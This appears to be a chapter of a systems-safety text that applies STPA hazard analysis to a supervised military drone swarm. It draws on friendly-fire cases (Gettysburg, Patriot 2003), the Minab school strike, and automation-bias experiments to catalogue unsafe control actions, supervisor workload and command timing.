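On 22 December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 fighter that was returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. *Gettysburg* is a crewed ship, not a swarm, and its commanding officer decided to fire. The case is relevant because the officer, like a fleet controller, relied on a picture that people and machines had assembled from several sources.

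The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had been attacking the strike group with drones and anti-ship missiles. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, the cruiser fired two missiles at two friendly jets within about a minute. The first missile hit its target after both crew members had decided to eject, and the second passed behind the other jet. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

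TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship missile. Several sources of feedback that might have corrected this were in poor condition:

- Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share positions, had suffered repeated outages.
- Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), which sends an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, had several intermittent faults. One of them was "stale IFF video".
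- The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, until shortly before the shots.
- The radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar.

The watchstanders, the sailors on duty at the consoles, did not know IFF was not working. Air Force Times reports that observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and that the crew had tagged the two jets as "unknown".

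In STPA's terms the finding reads:

**The commanding officer provides the order to fire when the aircraft is friendly.**

Everything else is a cause, whether it lay in the equipment, in what the crew believed about it, or in the organisation. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the strike group. According to investigators quoted by TWZ, the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. Writing the entry as "fires on stale IFF data" would have hidden most of these causes.

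Stale IFF returns were one of several faults behind the shootdown, and the investigators judged the decision to fire wrong given all the information the commanding officer had. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they blamed this officer most heavily but also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The public version of their report is heavily redacted, so outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed.

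The belief that IFF was working matters because a missing reply is weaker evidence of a missile when the equipment is faulty. Suppose an enemy missile never answers a challenge, and a friendly aircraft fails to answer 1 time in 100. If the two were equally likely beforehand, an object that doesn't answer is a missile with a probability of 99 per cent. If a fault makes the equipment miss half of the friendly answers, that probability falls to 66 per cent, but an operator who doesn't know about the fault will still take it to be 99. A fleet controller that identifies objects electronically therefore needs to include the health of its identification equipment in its process model, alongside the identity of the object.

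### Remedies and the commands they hold back

Every safeguard against wrong Engage commands will sometimes block a correct one. If the convoy is under attack at that moment, the safeguard causes UCA-5, the failure to attack a listed target that the weapon could have hit.

Age limits are easy to implement and test, but they have to assume that the target is moving at its top speed. If a guided weapon tolerates 60 metres of target movement and a vehicle can reach 15 metres per second, the limit is 4 seconds. If the vehicle is actually moving at 3 metres per second, an observation stays good for 20 seconds, and the fleet controller needlessly refuses every attack based on data between 4 and 20 seconds old. Designers can set the limit by type of vehicle or terrain, but then a wrong classification produces a wrong limit.

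Data age limits based on movement don't protect against changes that involve no movement. On 28 February 2026 a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and that the main targeting database still listed the site as military. An analyst had recorded changes there in 2019, but in a separate system. A building's speed is zero, so T < r/v would allow imagery of any age, even though the building's use had changed. Records of use need their own age limit, based on how quickly a use can change.

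A limit on data age also has to stop the command when the data is too old. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites a CNN report that the Pentagon's targeting systems flagged some records as out of date. CNN's sources said that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway, and two of the sources said the reason was "expediency". US officials neither confirmed nor denied this, and the Pentagon was still withholding its own report in October 2026. If the account is right, the age check worked, but the people who received its warnings could ignore them.

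A fresh check before release removes the earlier delays. In the vehicle example, a drone that looks again just before firing eliminates the 8 seconds of observation, link and decision, but the vehicle can still move up to 150 metres during the 10 seconds of flight. The check is therefore most useful together with guidance in flight. It also requires a clear view of the object, so an enemy who can produce smoke or jam a sensor can prevent the swarm from firing at all, and the convoy may be harmed as a result.

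Checks take time and people as well. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. If rechecking one target takes an analyst an hour, that pace would occupy about 42 analysts around the clock. Planners can do much of this work before a campaign begins, but not for vehicles that a swarm finds while flying. A second look through the same sensor mainly confirms where the object is. If an error in a database caused the original misidentification, a sharper picture of the building may not correct it.

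**Refusal when identity is uncertain** addresses the error on *Gettysburg* most directly, but it has the most serious drawback, because a ship that holds its fire whenever an object is "unknown" may be hit by a real missile. Leveson and Thomas give a civilian example of a safeguard that blocked a command when it was needed. Airliner software blocks the thrust reversers unless it detects that the aircraft is on the ground, because using them in the air is dangerous. When one aircraft landed on a very wet runway, its wheels slid on the water and the software did not detect the landing. The pilots could not use the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

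The certainty required before attacking depends on how bad each error would be. If attacking a friendly or protected object is k times as bad as failing to attack an enemy, attacking is the lesser risk only when the probability that the target is an enemy exceeds k/(k + 1). This threshold is 50 per cent when the two errors are equally bad and 91 per cent when k = 10. STPA doesn't provide either value, so stakeholders have to choose k, and the probability has to come from tests of the identification equipment.

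Referring uncertain cases to the supervisor uses up the time that the age limit allows. If the supervisor takes 5 seconds to answer, the vehicle can travel another 75 metres, so the fleet controller must then check its position again. The most defensible arrangement for the example swarm is an enforced age limit, a guided weapon that keeps observing the target, and identification by at least two sources that do not share a database or a sensor. These measures will still prevent some attacks that would have protected the convoy. The designers should record those cases as known instances of UCA-5 so that the convoy's commander does not rely on the swarm to attack in them.

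### Catalogue entries for commands wrongly provided

Old or wrong information can also make the other four commands unsafe. Abort and Return end an activity, which can leave the convoy with no one watching the road. Approve Plan determines which targets are authorised, so a supervisor who approves a plan that lists a school makes the school an authorised target. The resulting attack counts as a hazard only under the part of H-1 about protected people, which is why P-1 refers to protected people.

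P stands for "provided". P-9 restates UCA-1, while P-10 and P-11 replace UCA-3 and UCA-4 with the extended versions. The last column gives one possible cause of each entry, separately from the context. The table omits approvals that last longer than their plans because that is a timing problem.

| Entry | Unsafe control action | Hazards | One possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-1 | The supervisor provides Approve Plan when an attack on a listed target would put protected people within the weapon's reach | H-1 | The imagery predates a change in the building's use |
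| P-2 | The supervisor provides Approve Plan when the planned routes bring drones closer than the minimum separation | H-2 | The display shows each route separately |
| P-3 | The supervisor provides Approve Plan when the plan takes a drone outside its authorised area or time | H-3 | The map shows an old boundary |
| P-4 | The supervisor provides Abort when the convoy is on the road and depends on the swarm | H-4 | The supervisor believes the convoy has arrived |
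| P-5 | The supervisor provides Abort when stopping the plan leaves drones on conflicting courses | H-2 | The fleet controller stops its separation commands along with the plan |
| P-6 | The fleet controller provides Assign Task when the task lies outside the drone's authorised area | H-3 | A position in the task has the wrong coordinates |
| P-7 | The fleet controller provides Assign Task when the drone lacks the battery charge or the sensor for a task on which people depend | H-4 | The drone's last health report is old |
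| P-8 | The fleet controller provides Assign Task for a new job when the drone is the only one watching a road the convoy has yet to pass | H-4 | The fleet controller counts a lost drone as still on watch |
| P-9 | The fleet controller provides Engage when the object is not an authorised target | H-1 | The identification equipment has failed without an alert |
| P-10 | The fleet controller provides Engage when the object is outside the aim area or could leave it before the weapon arrives | H-1 | The track is older than the limit |
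| P-11 | The fleet controller provides Engage when protected people are within the weapon's reach or could enter it before the weapon arrives | H-1 | The drone's camera covers only the target |
| P-12 | The fleet controller provides Return when the drone's route home brings it closer to another drone than the minimum separation | H-2 | The other drone's position report is waiting in the link |
| P-13 | The fleet controller provides Return when the drone is the only one watching a road the convoy has yet to pass | H-4 | The replacement drone has not reported that it turned back |
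| P-14 | The fleet controller provides Return when the route home leads outside the drone's authorised area | H-3 | The stored route predates a change in the airspace |

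## Commands withheld when they are needed: aborts and automation bias

If the fleet controller orders one of the wrong attacks in the catalogue, the supervisor's Abort command is the last chance to stop it. That chance can pass without anyone giving a command at all, so the analyst records it under the guide word "not provided":

**W-1: The supervisor does not provide Abort when a drone is about to engage an unauthorised target [H-1].**

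Inverting W-1 (W stands for "withheld") gives the rule that the supervisor must provide Abort in the situation W-1 describes. Programmers can build such a rule into software, but a person can follow it only if they can see the target, have enough time to judge it and have the authority to stop the attack.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output or actions instead of checking them oneself, is only one possible cause of W-1. Remedies for it do little about the other causes.

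### Why a supervisor might not abort

| Cause | Example in the swarm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor did not see the problem | The display shows that a drone is attacking, but not what it is attacking | Show the target and the evidence for it |
| Overload | The supervisor is dealing with an alert from another drone | Fewer alerts, fewer drones or more people |
| Lack of authority | Standing orders reserve the decision to stop a mission for a commander who is not available | Let the supervisor abort without asking |
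| Automation bias | The display reads "target confirmed", and the supervisor does not look at the video beside it | Make checking the video part of the job |

In all four cases, the mission log would show only that no Abort came. Before blaming automation bias, an investigator therefore has to establish that the supervisor had the information, time and authority to act. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, an airliner's crew leave a malfunctioning brake computer switched on. They have a fault warning, but their operating procedures don't tell them to switch the computer off in response, so training them to be more sceptical of automation would not help.

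The supervisor may also have a good reason to hesitate, because abort stops the whole plan. Using it against one wrong attack can leave the convoy's road unwatched (entry P-4). A command to stop a single drone would remove much of this dilemma.

Harrington (2025) argues in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* that hazard analyses often include people only as operators and leave out the managers who set their working conditions. In one of her cases, a nurse in a Tennessee hospital gave a patient the wrong drug in 2017, and the patient died. The unit was badly understaffed, and the nurse was covering several parts of the hospital. The drug cabinet had gone through a hazard analysis, but the nurse's working conditions had not received the same scrutiny. An analyst working on W-1 should likewise ask who decided that one person would supervise twelve drones.

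An Abort that the supervisor sends but the swarm does not carry out, for example because the radio link loses it, is a loss scenario, like a Return order that a drone ignores. W-1 does not cover this case but can follow from it. Leveson and Thomas warn that controllers often assume an earlier command worked, especially when no feedback would show that it had failed. If the supervisor presses Abort once, hears nothing and does not press it again, the lost command is a loss scenario, and the failure to repeat it is an instance of W-1. An acknowledgement from each drone would help with both.

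### Errors of omission and commission

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. She distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person fails to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it, from errors of commission, in which a person follows an automated instruction without checking it or despite other information that contradicts it.

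Eighty students each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and they had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. It was correct for 88 events, silent for six and wrong for six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

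| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six on which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events on which the aid was correct | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid improved performance overall, but students who used it were much worse at noticing events it didn't announce. They missed 41 per cent of these events, compared with 3 per cent for people without an aid. They also followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions. Overconfidence in the aid doesn't seem to explain this, because on average the students thought it announced only 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent.

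The omission result means that a swarm designer cannot treat the alert system and the supervisor as independent safeguards. If the software misses 6 per cent of wrong attacks and an unaided person misses 3 per cent, the two together should miss about 0.2 per cent. If the person's miss rate rises to 41 per cent, together they miss 2.4 per cent, about fourteen times as many. Trained supervisors might do better than students, and the experiment counted any button press, even of the wrong button, as noticing the event. But it compared similar people doing the same task, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure.

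Omission errors are the closest laboratory match to W-1, since in both cases a person does nothing because no alert appeared. The results on commission errors mainly concern accepting advice, but they also have some bearing on aborts. If a supervisor doubts a target but drops those doubts after reading a mistaken "target confirmed", the supervisor follows the wrong advice by not aborting.

### Experiments on accepting advice

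More recent military experiments have tested only whether people accept advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from their shape. Participants practised on five aircraft, then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more. After most answers, they received a recommendation, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their minds. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

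People with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent probability of changing their answer after AI advice. The probability rose to 25 per cent for people with some background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as evidence that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, the figures include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on the advice rather than error.

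Horowitz and Kahn designed the survey partly because earlier research had narrow samples or did not extend to AI. They list Cummings's 2004 paper *Automation bias in intelligent time critical decision support systems* among that research. Its subject is closer to the situation of the supervisor, who receives recommendations from software and has limited time to decide.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). In the easier rounds with AI advice, counting trials in which the advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets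 and 18.2 per cent for the public, adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, background in AI and trust in AI.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the public had answered three years earlier. The experimenters also prepared the recommendation themselves and only labeled it "AI", so the results do not show how officers respond to a working system that can explain or justify its advice.

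Neither survey tested anything like W-1. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving a recommendation, so the experimenters could not observe a failure to act when no alert came, a limitation Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. The low rate among cadets is encouraging for supervisors who must approve attacks, but it is weak evidence about supervisors who must notice an attack and stop it.

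### Reducing the bias without creating distrust

In a separate experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. A second supervisor may still share the workload, but designers should not assume that two people watching the same display will catch what one would miss, particularly if each expects the other to abort.

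Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied professional pilots in airline-type cockpits. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who reported already feeling accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this pattern afterwards, and more careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

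Making supervisors more suspicious has a drawback, because people also reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues found that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and members of the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably overstate distrust, because they seem to include people who kept an answer that already agreed with the advice. With five easy rounds per cadet and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, 236 cadets would produce about 524 trials with advice, close to the 516 in the comparison.

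In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, and according to Kahn and colleagues its crew had rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. A distrustful supervisor in the example swarm might similarly abort a sound plan while the convoy depended on it. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters said the source of the advice was well tested. This suggests that general warnings would help supervisors less than knowing how reliable the system is in the conditions they face, including which kinds of object it tends to misidentify.

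### The Patriot losses of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry.

Patriot is an air and missile defence system that classifies what its radar detects. It displayed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The aircraft did not answer an electronic identification challenge because its equipment had a fault unknown to its crew. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew had a limited picture of the air traffic.

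The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry found that they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The inquiry also found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence, but it judged both those rules and the computer's criteria too loose. In STPA's terms, the crew wrongly provided a launch command, so this is not an instance of W-1. It is relevant to aborts because the crew could have kept the machine's error from killing anyone, but had little time and incomplete feedback.

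A Patriot battery also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during the same campaign, killing its pilot. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined both losses and described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic. Operators had learned to trust the software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq Patriot engaged ballistic missiles nine times while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The Board called for more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training.

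*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that two of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft, which shows how dangerous a decision to fire was. But only about one sortie in 20,000 ended in such a loss, so crews would get almost no practice at catching the error unless their training supplied it.

Hawley, who studied the losses for the Army, agreed that automation bias was present but traced it to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified some objects, but operator training did not cover this. Drills rewarded routine over judgement, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing from that year, which said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against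 ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track other air traffic "have atrophied". The RAF inquiry named eight contributory factors in the Tornado's loss and did not rank them, so nobody can say how much of the loss was due to trust.

### Twelve drones and one person's time

Automation is supposed to free the supervisor for decisions such as whether to abort. Johnson (2021), in *STPA Hazard Analysis of Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerials Systems*, notes wide agreement that one person can supervise many aircraft only if automation takes over their low-level control. Whether that leaves enough time for those decisions depends on how often the supervisor has to attend to the automation.

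Suppose each of the twelve drones raises one alert every two minutes, and the supervisor needs 15 seconds to deal with it. For n drones that each raise an alert every T seconds, with s seconds of work per alert, the share of the supervisor's time in use is

U = ns/T = 12 × 15/120 = 1.5

Six alerts arrive each minute and the supervisor can handle four, so after ten minutes 20 are waiting. If the supervisor takes them in order, a new alert then waits five minutes, which is far too long to stop an attack. Taking the newest first would get some alerts a prompt answer, but a third of all alerts would never be answered.

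Eight drones would fill the supervisor's time completely. With twelve, the supervisor could spend at most 10 seconds on each alert without falling behind. If checking a target properly takes 15 seconds, the supervisor has to accept some of the software's reports without a full check. Even a perfectly sceptical supervisor would have to do this for lack of time, though an observer might call it automation bias.

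The fleet controller could instead show only the more serious alerts. If these arrive at random and each takes exactly 15 seconds to handle, queueing theory gives an average wait of Us/(2(1 − U)) before the supervisor starts on one, where s is the 15-second handling time and U is the fraction of the supervisor's time spent handling these alerts.

| Alerts shown | Share of time in use | Average wait | Average time until the supervisor finishes |
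|---|---|---|---|
| All, 6 a minute | 150% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
| Half, 3 a minute | 75% | 22.5 s | 37.5 s |
| A third, 2 a minute | 50% | 7.5 s | 22.5 s |

If a drone attacks 30 seconds after raising an alert, reducing the alerts shown to half is not enough, even though the supervisor is then idle a quarter of the time. Showing only a third works on average, but some alerts will still wait too long. Waits would be longer in a real mission, where alerts would tend to arrive together because one ambush can trigger several drones at once.

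Filtering reduces overload, but it relies more on the software to choose what the supervisor sees. If the filter hides a wrong attack, the supervisor gets no alert, and the students in Skitka's study often missed events that the software did not announce. Designers should therefore always show proposed attacks and start by filtering out routine reports about battery charge or position.

### What the supervisor's silence means

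Overload, automation bias and missing feedback can all keep the supervisor from sending a command. Whether an attack then goes ahead depends on the design. In the example swarm, once the supervisor has approved a plan, each attack proceeds unless the supervisor sends Abort. The designers could instead require a separate command, Approve Attack, before each weapon release.

| Design | The supervisor is silent and the target is unauthorised | The supervisor is silent and a listed target is attacking the convoy |
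|---|---|---|
| The swarm acts unless vetoed | The attack goes ahead [H-1] | The attack goes ahead and protects the convoy |
| The swarm acts only if approved | No attack takes place | No attack takes place, and the convoy is unprotected [H-4] |

If attacks go ahead unless the supervisor vetoes them, a missing response is dangerous when the software has chosen the wrong target, so W-1 matters most. Requiring approval instead makes a missing response dangerous when the convoy needs help. The catalogue would then need a new entry: the supervisor does not provide Approve Attack when a listed target is attacking the convoy [H-4]. If a third of the alerts were proposed attacks and went unanswered, the veto design would carry out two unreviewed attacks a minute, while the approval design would hold back two a minute, including any that the convoy needed.

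Requiring approval protects bystanders when the supervisor is absent or busy, but it protects them much less if the supervisor approves whatever the software recommends. The Patriot launch required a decision from the crew, and they chose to launch. Hawley says that soldiers who accept Patriot's recommendations uncritically are not exercising effective control. People followed wrong recommendations 65 per cent of the time in Skitka's experiment, while the estimate for West Point cadets was about 8 per cent. The tasks differed too much for either number to predict what a drone supervisor would do, so designers would have to test their own operators on their own display.

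A veto lets the fleet respond faster than a requirement for approval does. If an attacker will reach the convoy in 20 seconds and the supervisor needs 22.5 seconds to finish with an alert, approval will usually come too late. But if the supervisor has no time to use the veto, the fleet controller's identification is the only check. The software then has to meet the earlier threshold (91 per cent if a wrong attack is ten times as bad as a missed one) on the proposed attacks that the supervisor doesn't answer, which may be the confusing ones.

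Many proposed attacks are not urgent. If a vehicle is parked near the road and the convoy is still an hour away, the decision can wait, and an operator's failure to respond does little harm. The example swarm should therefore require approval for each attack by default. Only when a listed target is already attacking the convoy should the swarm attack unless the operator vetoes it. The stakeholders should agree on this exception before the mission, because it increases the risk to bystanders to reduce the risk to the convoy.

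With two rules, the supervisor may mistake which one is in force. They may stay silent, believing that the swarm needs approval to attack, when the fleet controller has detected an attack on the convoy and switched to the veto rule. If the detection was false, the swarm may then carry out an unauthorised attack without anyone realising that silence now permits it. The display has to show which rule is in force, and a separate alert has to signal the switch. The fleet controller should also warn the convoy to stop when a request for approval goes unanswered, so that silence under the approval rule endangers fewer people.

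### Catalogue entries for withheld commands

The other commands can be dangerous to withhold as well. One case does not fit the existing hazards. If the fleet controller fails to recall a drone before its battery runs low, the drone may fall on someone, yet it may still be inside its authorised area, well clear of other drones and not needed by the convoy. The list of hazards therefore gains an entry:

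- H-5: A drone does not have enough power to reach a safe landing place [L-1, L-2].

P-7, which concerns giving a task to a drone without enough charge, can now lead to H-5 as well as H-4. In the table below, W-9 restates UCA-5, which still conflicts with the rules on bystanders and authorisation.

| Entry | Unsafe control action | Hazards | One possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| W-1 | The supervisor does not provide Abort when a drone is about to engage an unauthorised target | H-1 | The supervisor accepts "target confirmed" without looking at the video |
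| W-2 | The supervisor does not provide Abort when an attack would put protected people within the weapon's reach | H-1 | Alerts from other drones take up the supervisor's time |
| W-3 | The supervisor does not provide Abort when the plan is taking a drone outside its authorised area or time | H-3 | Standing orders require a commander's consent |
| W-4 | The supervisor does not provide Abort when the plan has put drones on conflicting courses and stopping it would separate them | H-2 | No alert appears, and the supervisor relies on alerts |
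| W-5 | The supervisor does not provide Approve Plan when the convoy depends on tasks in the proposed plan | H-4 | The proposal is waiting behind a backlog of alerts |
| W-6 | The supervisor does not provide Approve Plan when the current plan lists a site with protected people and the proposed plan removes it | H-1 | The display presents the correction as a routine update |
| W-7 | The fleet controller does not provide Assign Task when no drone is watching a road the convoy has yet to pass | H-4 | The fleet controller assumes that an earlier assignment took effect |
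| W-8 | The fleet controller does not provide Assign Task when a drone needs a new task to stay inside its authorised area | H-3 | The software has no rule for a boundary that moves during a mission |
| W-9 | The fleet controller does not provide Engage when a listed target is attacking the convoy and the error in its position is within the weapon's effect | H-4 | The age limit rejects an observation that is still accurate |
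| W-10 | The fleet controller does not provide Return when the drone has only enough power left to reach a safe landing place | H-5 | The estimate of remaining power ignores a headwind |
| W-11 | The fleet controller does not provide Return when the drone's permission to be in the area is about to run out | H-3 | The drone's task has no end time |
| W-12 | The fleet controller does not provide Return when a fault prevents the drone from keeping its distance from others | H-2 | The drone's health report does not cover that fault |

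## Commands given too early, too late or out of order

Entry W-10 covers a fleet controller that does not recall a drone while the drone still has enough power to get home. A controller may also send Return a minute too late. The mission log then shows the right command sent to the right drone, but the drone still comes down short of its landing place. The analyst therefore has to establish when a command like Return is safe, as well as whether it is safe at all.

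### The safe time window

A command's safe time window runs from the earliest moment e to the latest moment l at which the command can take effect without leading to a hazard. For example, a drone may be watching the convoy's road while a replacement flies out to relieve it. If Return takes effect before the replacement is on watch, the road is unwatched (H-4). If it takes effect after the battery has run too low for the flight home, the drone cannot land safely (H-5). If the replacement is due at minute 40 and the battery limit is at minute 46, the window is six minutes long.

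Air traffic controllers use such windows every day. Angle of Attack's *AIM DECODED*, which reprints guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes assigned departure times that a pilot may miss by up to five minutes either way. Controllers can also issue a "release time", which sets an earliest departure but no latest one.

An early command is usually easier to repair than a late one. If Return arrives at minute 35, the drone can store it until minute 40. If the drone has already left, the fleet controller can send it back out while the battery lasts. By minute 48 the drone has too little charge to return, so the fleet controller must send a different command, such as an order to land on the nearest open ground. A drone should therefore hold an early Return, but refuse a late one and report the refusal. Engage is an exception, because nobody can recall a weapon released too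 early.

A late command can also do more harm than no command. A drone that never receives Return might land where it is when its battery runs low, whereas one that receives it late sets off for home without enough charge to get there and comes down on whatever is below it.

Delays on the radio link narrow the window for sending. If a message takes between d₁ and d₂ to arrive, the fleet controller has to send it between

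e − d₁ and l − d₂

so the window shrinks by the difference between the longest and shortest delay. If hills can hold a message up for anything from no time to two minutes, the fleet controller must send Return between minutes 40 and 44. If the delay could vary by more than six minutes, no sending time would be safe. Designers can avoid this by putting the time of execution in the command, for example by sending "return at minute 43" at minute 30. The fleet controller then relies on a forecast of when the replacement will arrive, and has to correct the order if the forecast turns out wrong.

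The window can also be empty. If the replacement cannot arrive before minute 48, any Return is either too early or too late. The fleet controller can work this out well in advance and warn the convoy to wait.

### Late approval in the 2021 study

The study behind the example swarm deals with timing through a single command. Johnson and colleagues analysed how an operator approves a course of action (COA), their name for a plan that the automation proposes for several aircraft. They give these examples of unsafe control actions for "Approve COA":

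| Guide word | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The operator does not approve a plan that fulfils the flight or mission objectives |
| Provided | The operator approves a plan that does not fulfil them |
| Too early, too late, out of order | The operator approves a plan too late, when it will no longer fulfil them |
| Stopped too soon, applied too long | Not applicable, because approval is a discrete command |

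Each of the three unsafe actions can lead to any of the study's three listed hazards: an incomplete mission, structural damage to an aircraft, or a violation of the separation rules. In both the second and third, the operator approves a bad plan. In the third, however, the plan was good when the operator received it, so a more careful review might not have helped.

The full analysis produced 130 loss scenarios. The paper describes three, all of them for late approval:

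1. **The operator does not know that the request is urgent.** It was not urgent when the fleet controller sent it, but the mission or the surroundings changed, and the system has no alert for that.
2. **The fleet controller revises the plan so often that the operator cannot assess it before the next version arrives.** The operator keeps reviewing and never decides.
3. **The plan stops fitting the mission between approval and execution.** The operator may have approved it far in advance, or may be unable to change it after approval. The aircraft may receive their orders late, the plan may have been infeasible from the start, or the system may have no means of detecting that an approved plan has become invalid.

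The third scenario fits the word "late" only loosely. An operator who approves a plan an hour ahead has acted early, and approving an infeasible plan is wrong at any time. Johnson and colleagues allow for this by noting that a scenario can belong to several unsafe control actions. But a designer who read only the heading might press operators to approve sooner, which would leave more time for an approved plan to become infeasible before it is carried out.

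The analysts used the scenarios to derive 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for the designers. One recommendation is to alert the operator when a task becomes urgent, which raises the question of how that alert should differ from ordinary feedback. Another is that constant replanning must never shut the operator out. The questions listed with it, which concern the third scenario more than the second, are who checks that an approved plan is still appropriate when the aircraft carry it out, who keeps track of finished tasks, and when an operator may approve in advance. The study used an abstract model, without flights or test operators, so its totals count only what the analysts wrote down.

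### Plans that change faster than anyone can review them

The second scenario depends on the time s that a review takes and the average time R between revisions. If revisions came at regular intervals, a supervisor who needed 60 seconds per review would finish every review if the interval were 61 seconds and none if it were 59. If revisions come at random and each one forces the supervisor to start again, the chance of finishing a given review is e^(−s/R), and the average time until the supervisor completes one is R(e^(s/R) − 1).

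| Average time between revisions | Chance of finishing a 60-second review | Average time until one review is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 120 s | 61% | 78 s |
| 60 s | 37% | 103 s |
| 30 s | 14% | 192 s |
| 20 s | 5% | 382 s |

In the last row, the supervisor works for more than six minutes without a pause to approve one plan, while a convoy travelling at 15 metres per second covers 5.7 kilometres. The supervisor can escape the cycle by approving a plan without reading all of it, but this replaces a late approval with one of the wrong approvals in the P entries.

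Experiments with simulated vehicles support part of this. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Real-time Replanning of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) starts from an earlier experiment in which software prompted operators at various intervals to consider new plans, which they could accept, reject or modify. More frequent prompts raised workload and lowered performance, according to *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*. When operators could adjust the rate themselves, most did, but Clare and colleagues found that the initial rate influenced the rates they chose later. Designers therefore need to consider the default even when operators can change it. Frequent prompts are a milder problem than a plan that vanishes halfway through a review, so these results are evidence about workload, not the endless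 cycle itself.

The simplest remedy is to freeze the plan while the supervisor reads it. The approved plan may then be a minute old, so the fleet controller has to check it against current facts before acting. Only changes that affect a hazard, such as a lost drone or people arriving near a target, should interrupt the freeze. A slightly shorter route can wait for the next plan.

### Permission that lasts too long or ends mid-task

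Johnson and colleagues leave duration out of their analysis because an operator approves a plan in an instant, but the resulting permission lasts much longer. Suppose the swarm may attack listed vehicles beside a road that is closed to residents until 15:00, when the convoy should have passed. If the permission runs until 16:00, an attack that the plan still allows could harm residents. If it ends at 14:00, the convoy may lose its protection halfway along the road.

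Which guide word catches these faults depends on how the supervisor grants permission.

| Design | Permission lasts too long | Permission ends too soon |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor keeps a switch on | Duration: applied too long | Duration: stopped too soon |
| The supervisor sends Start Permission and later Stop Permission | Timing: Stop Permission comes too late | Timing: Stop Permission comes too early |
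| The supervisor sends one approval with an end time | Provided: the end time is too late | Provided: the end time is too early |

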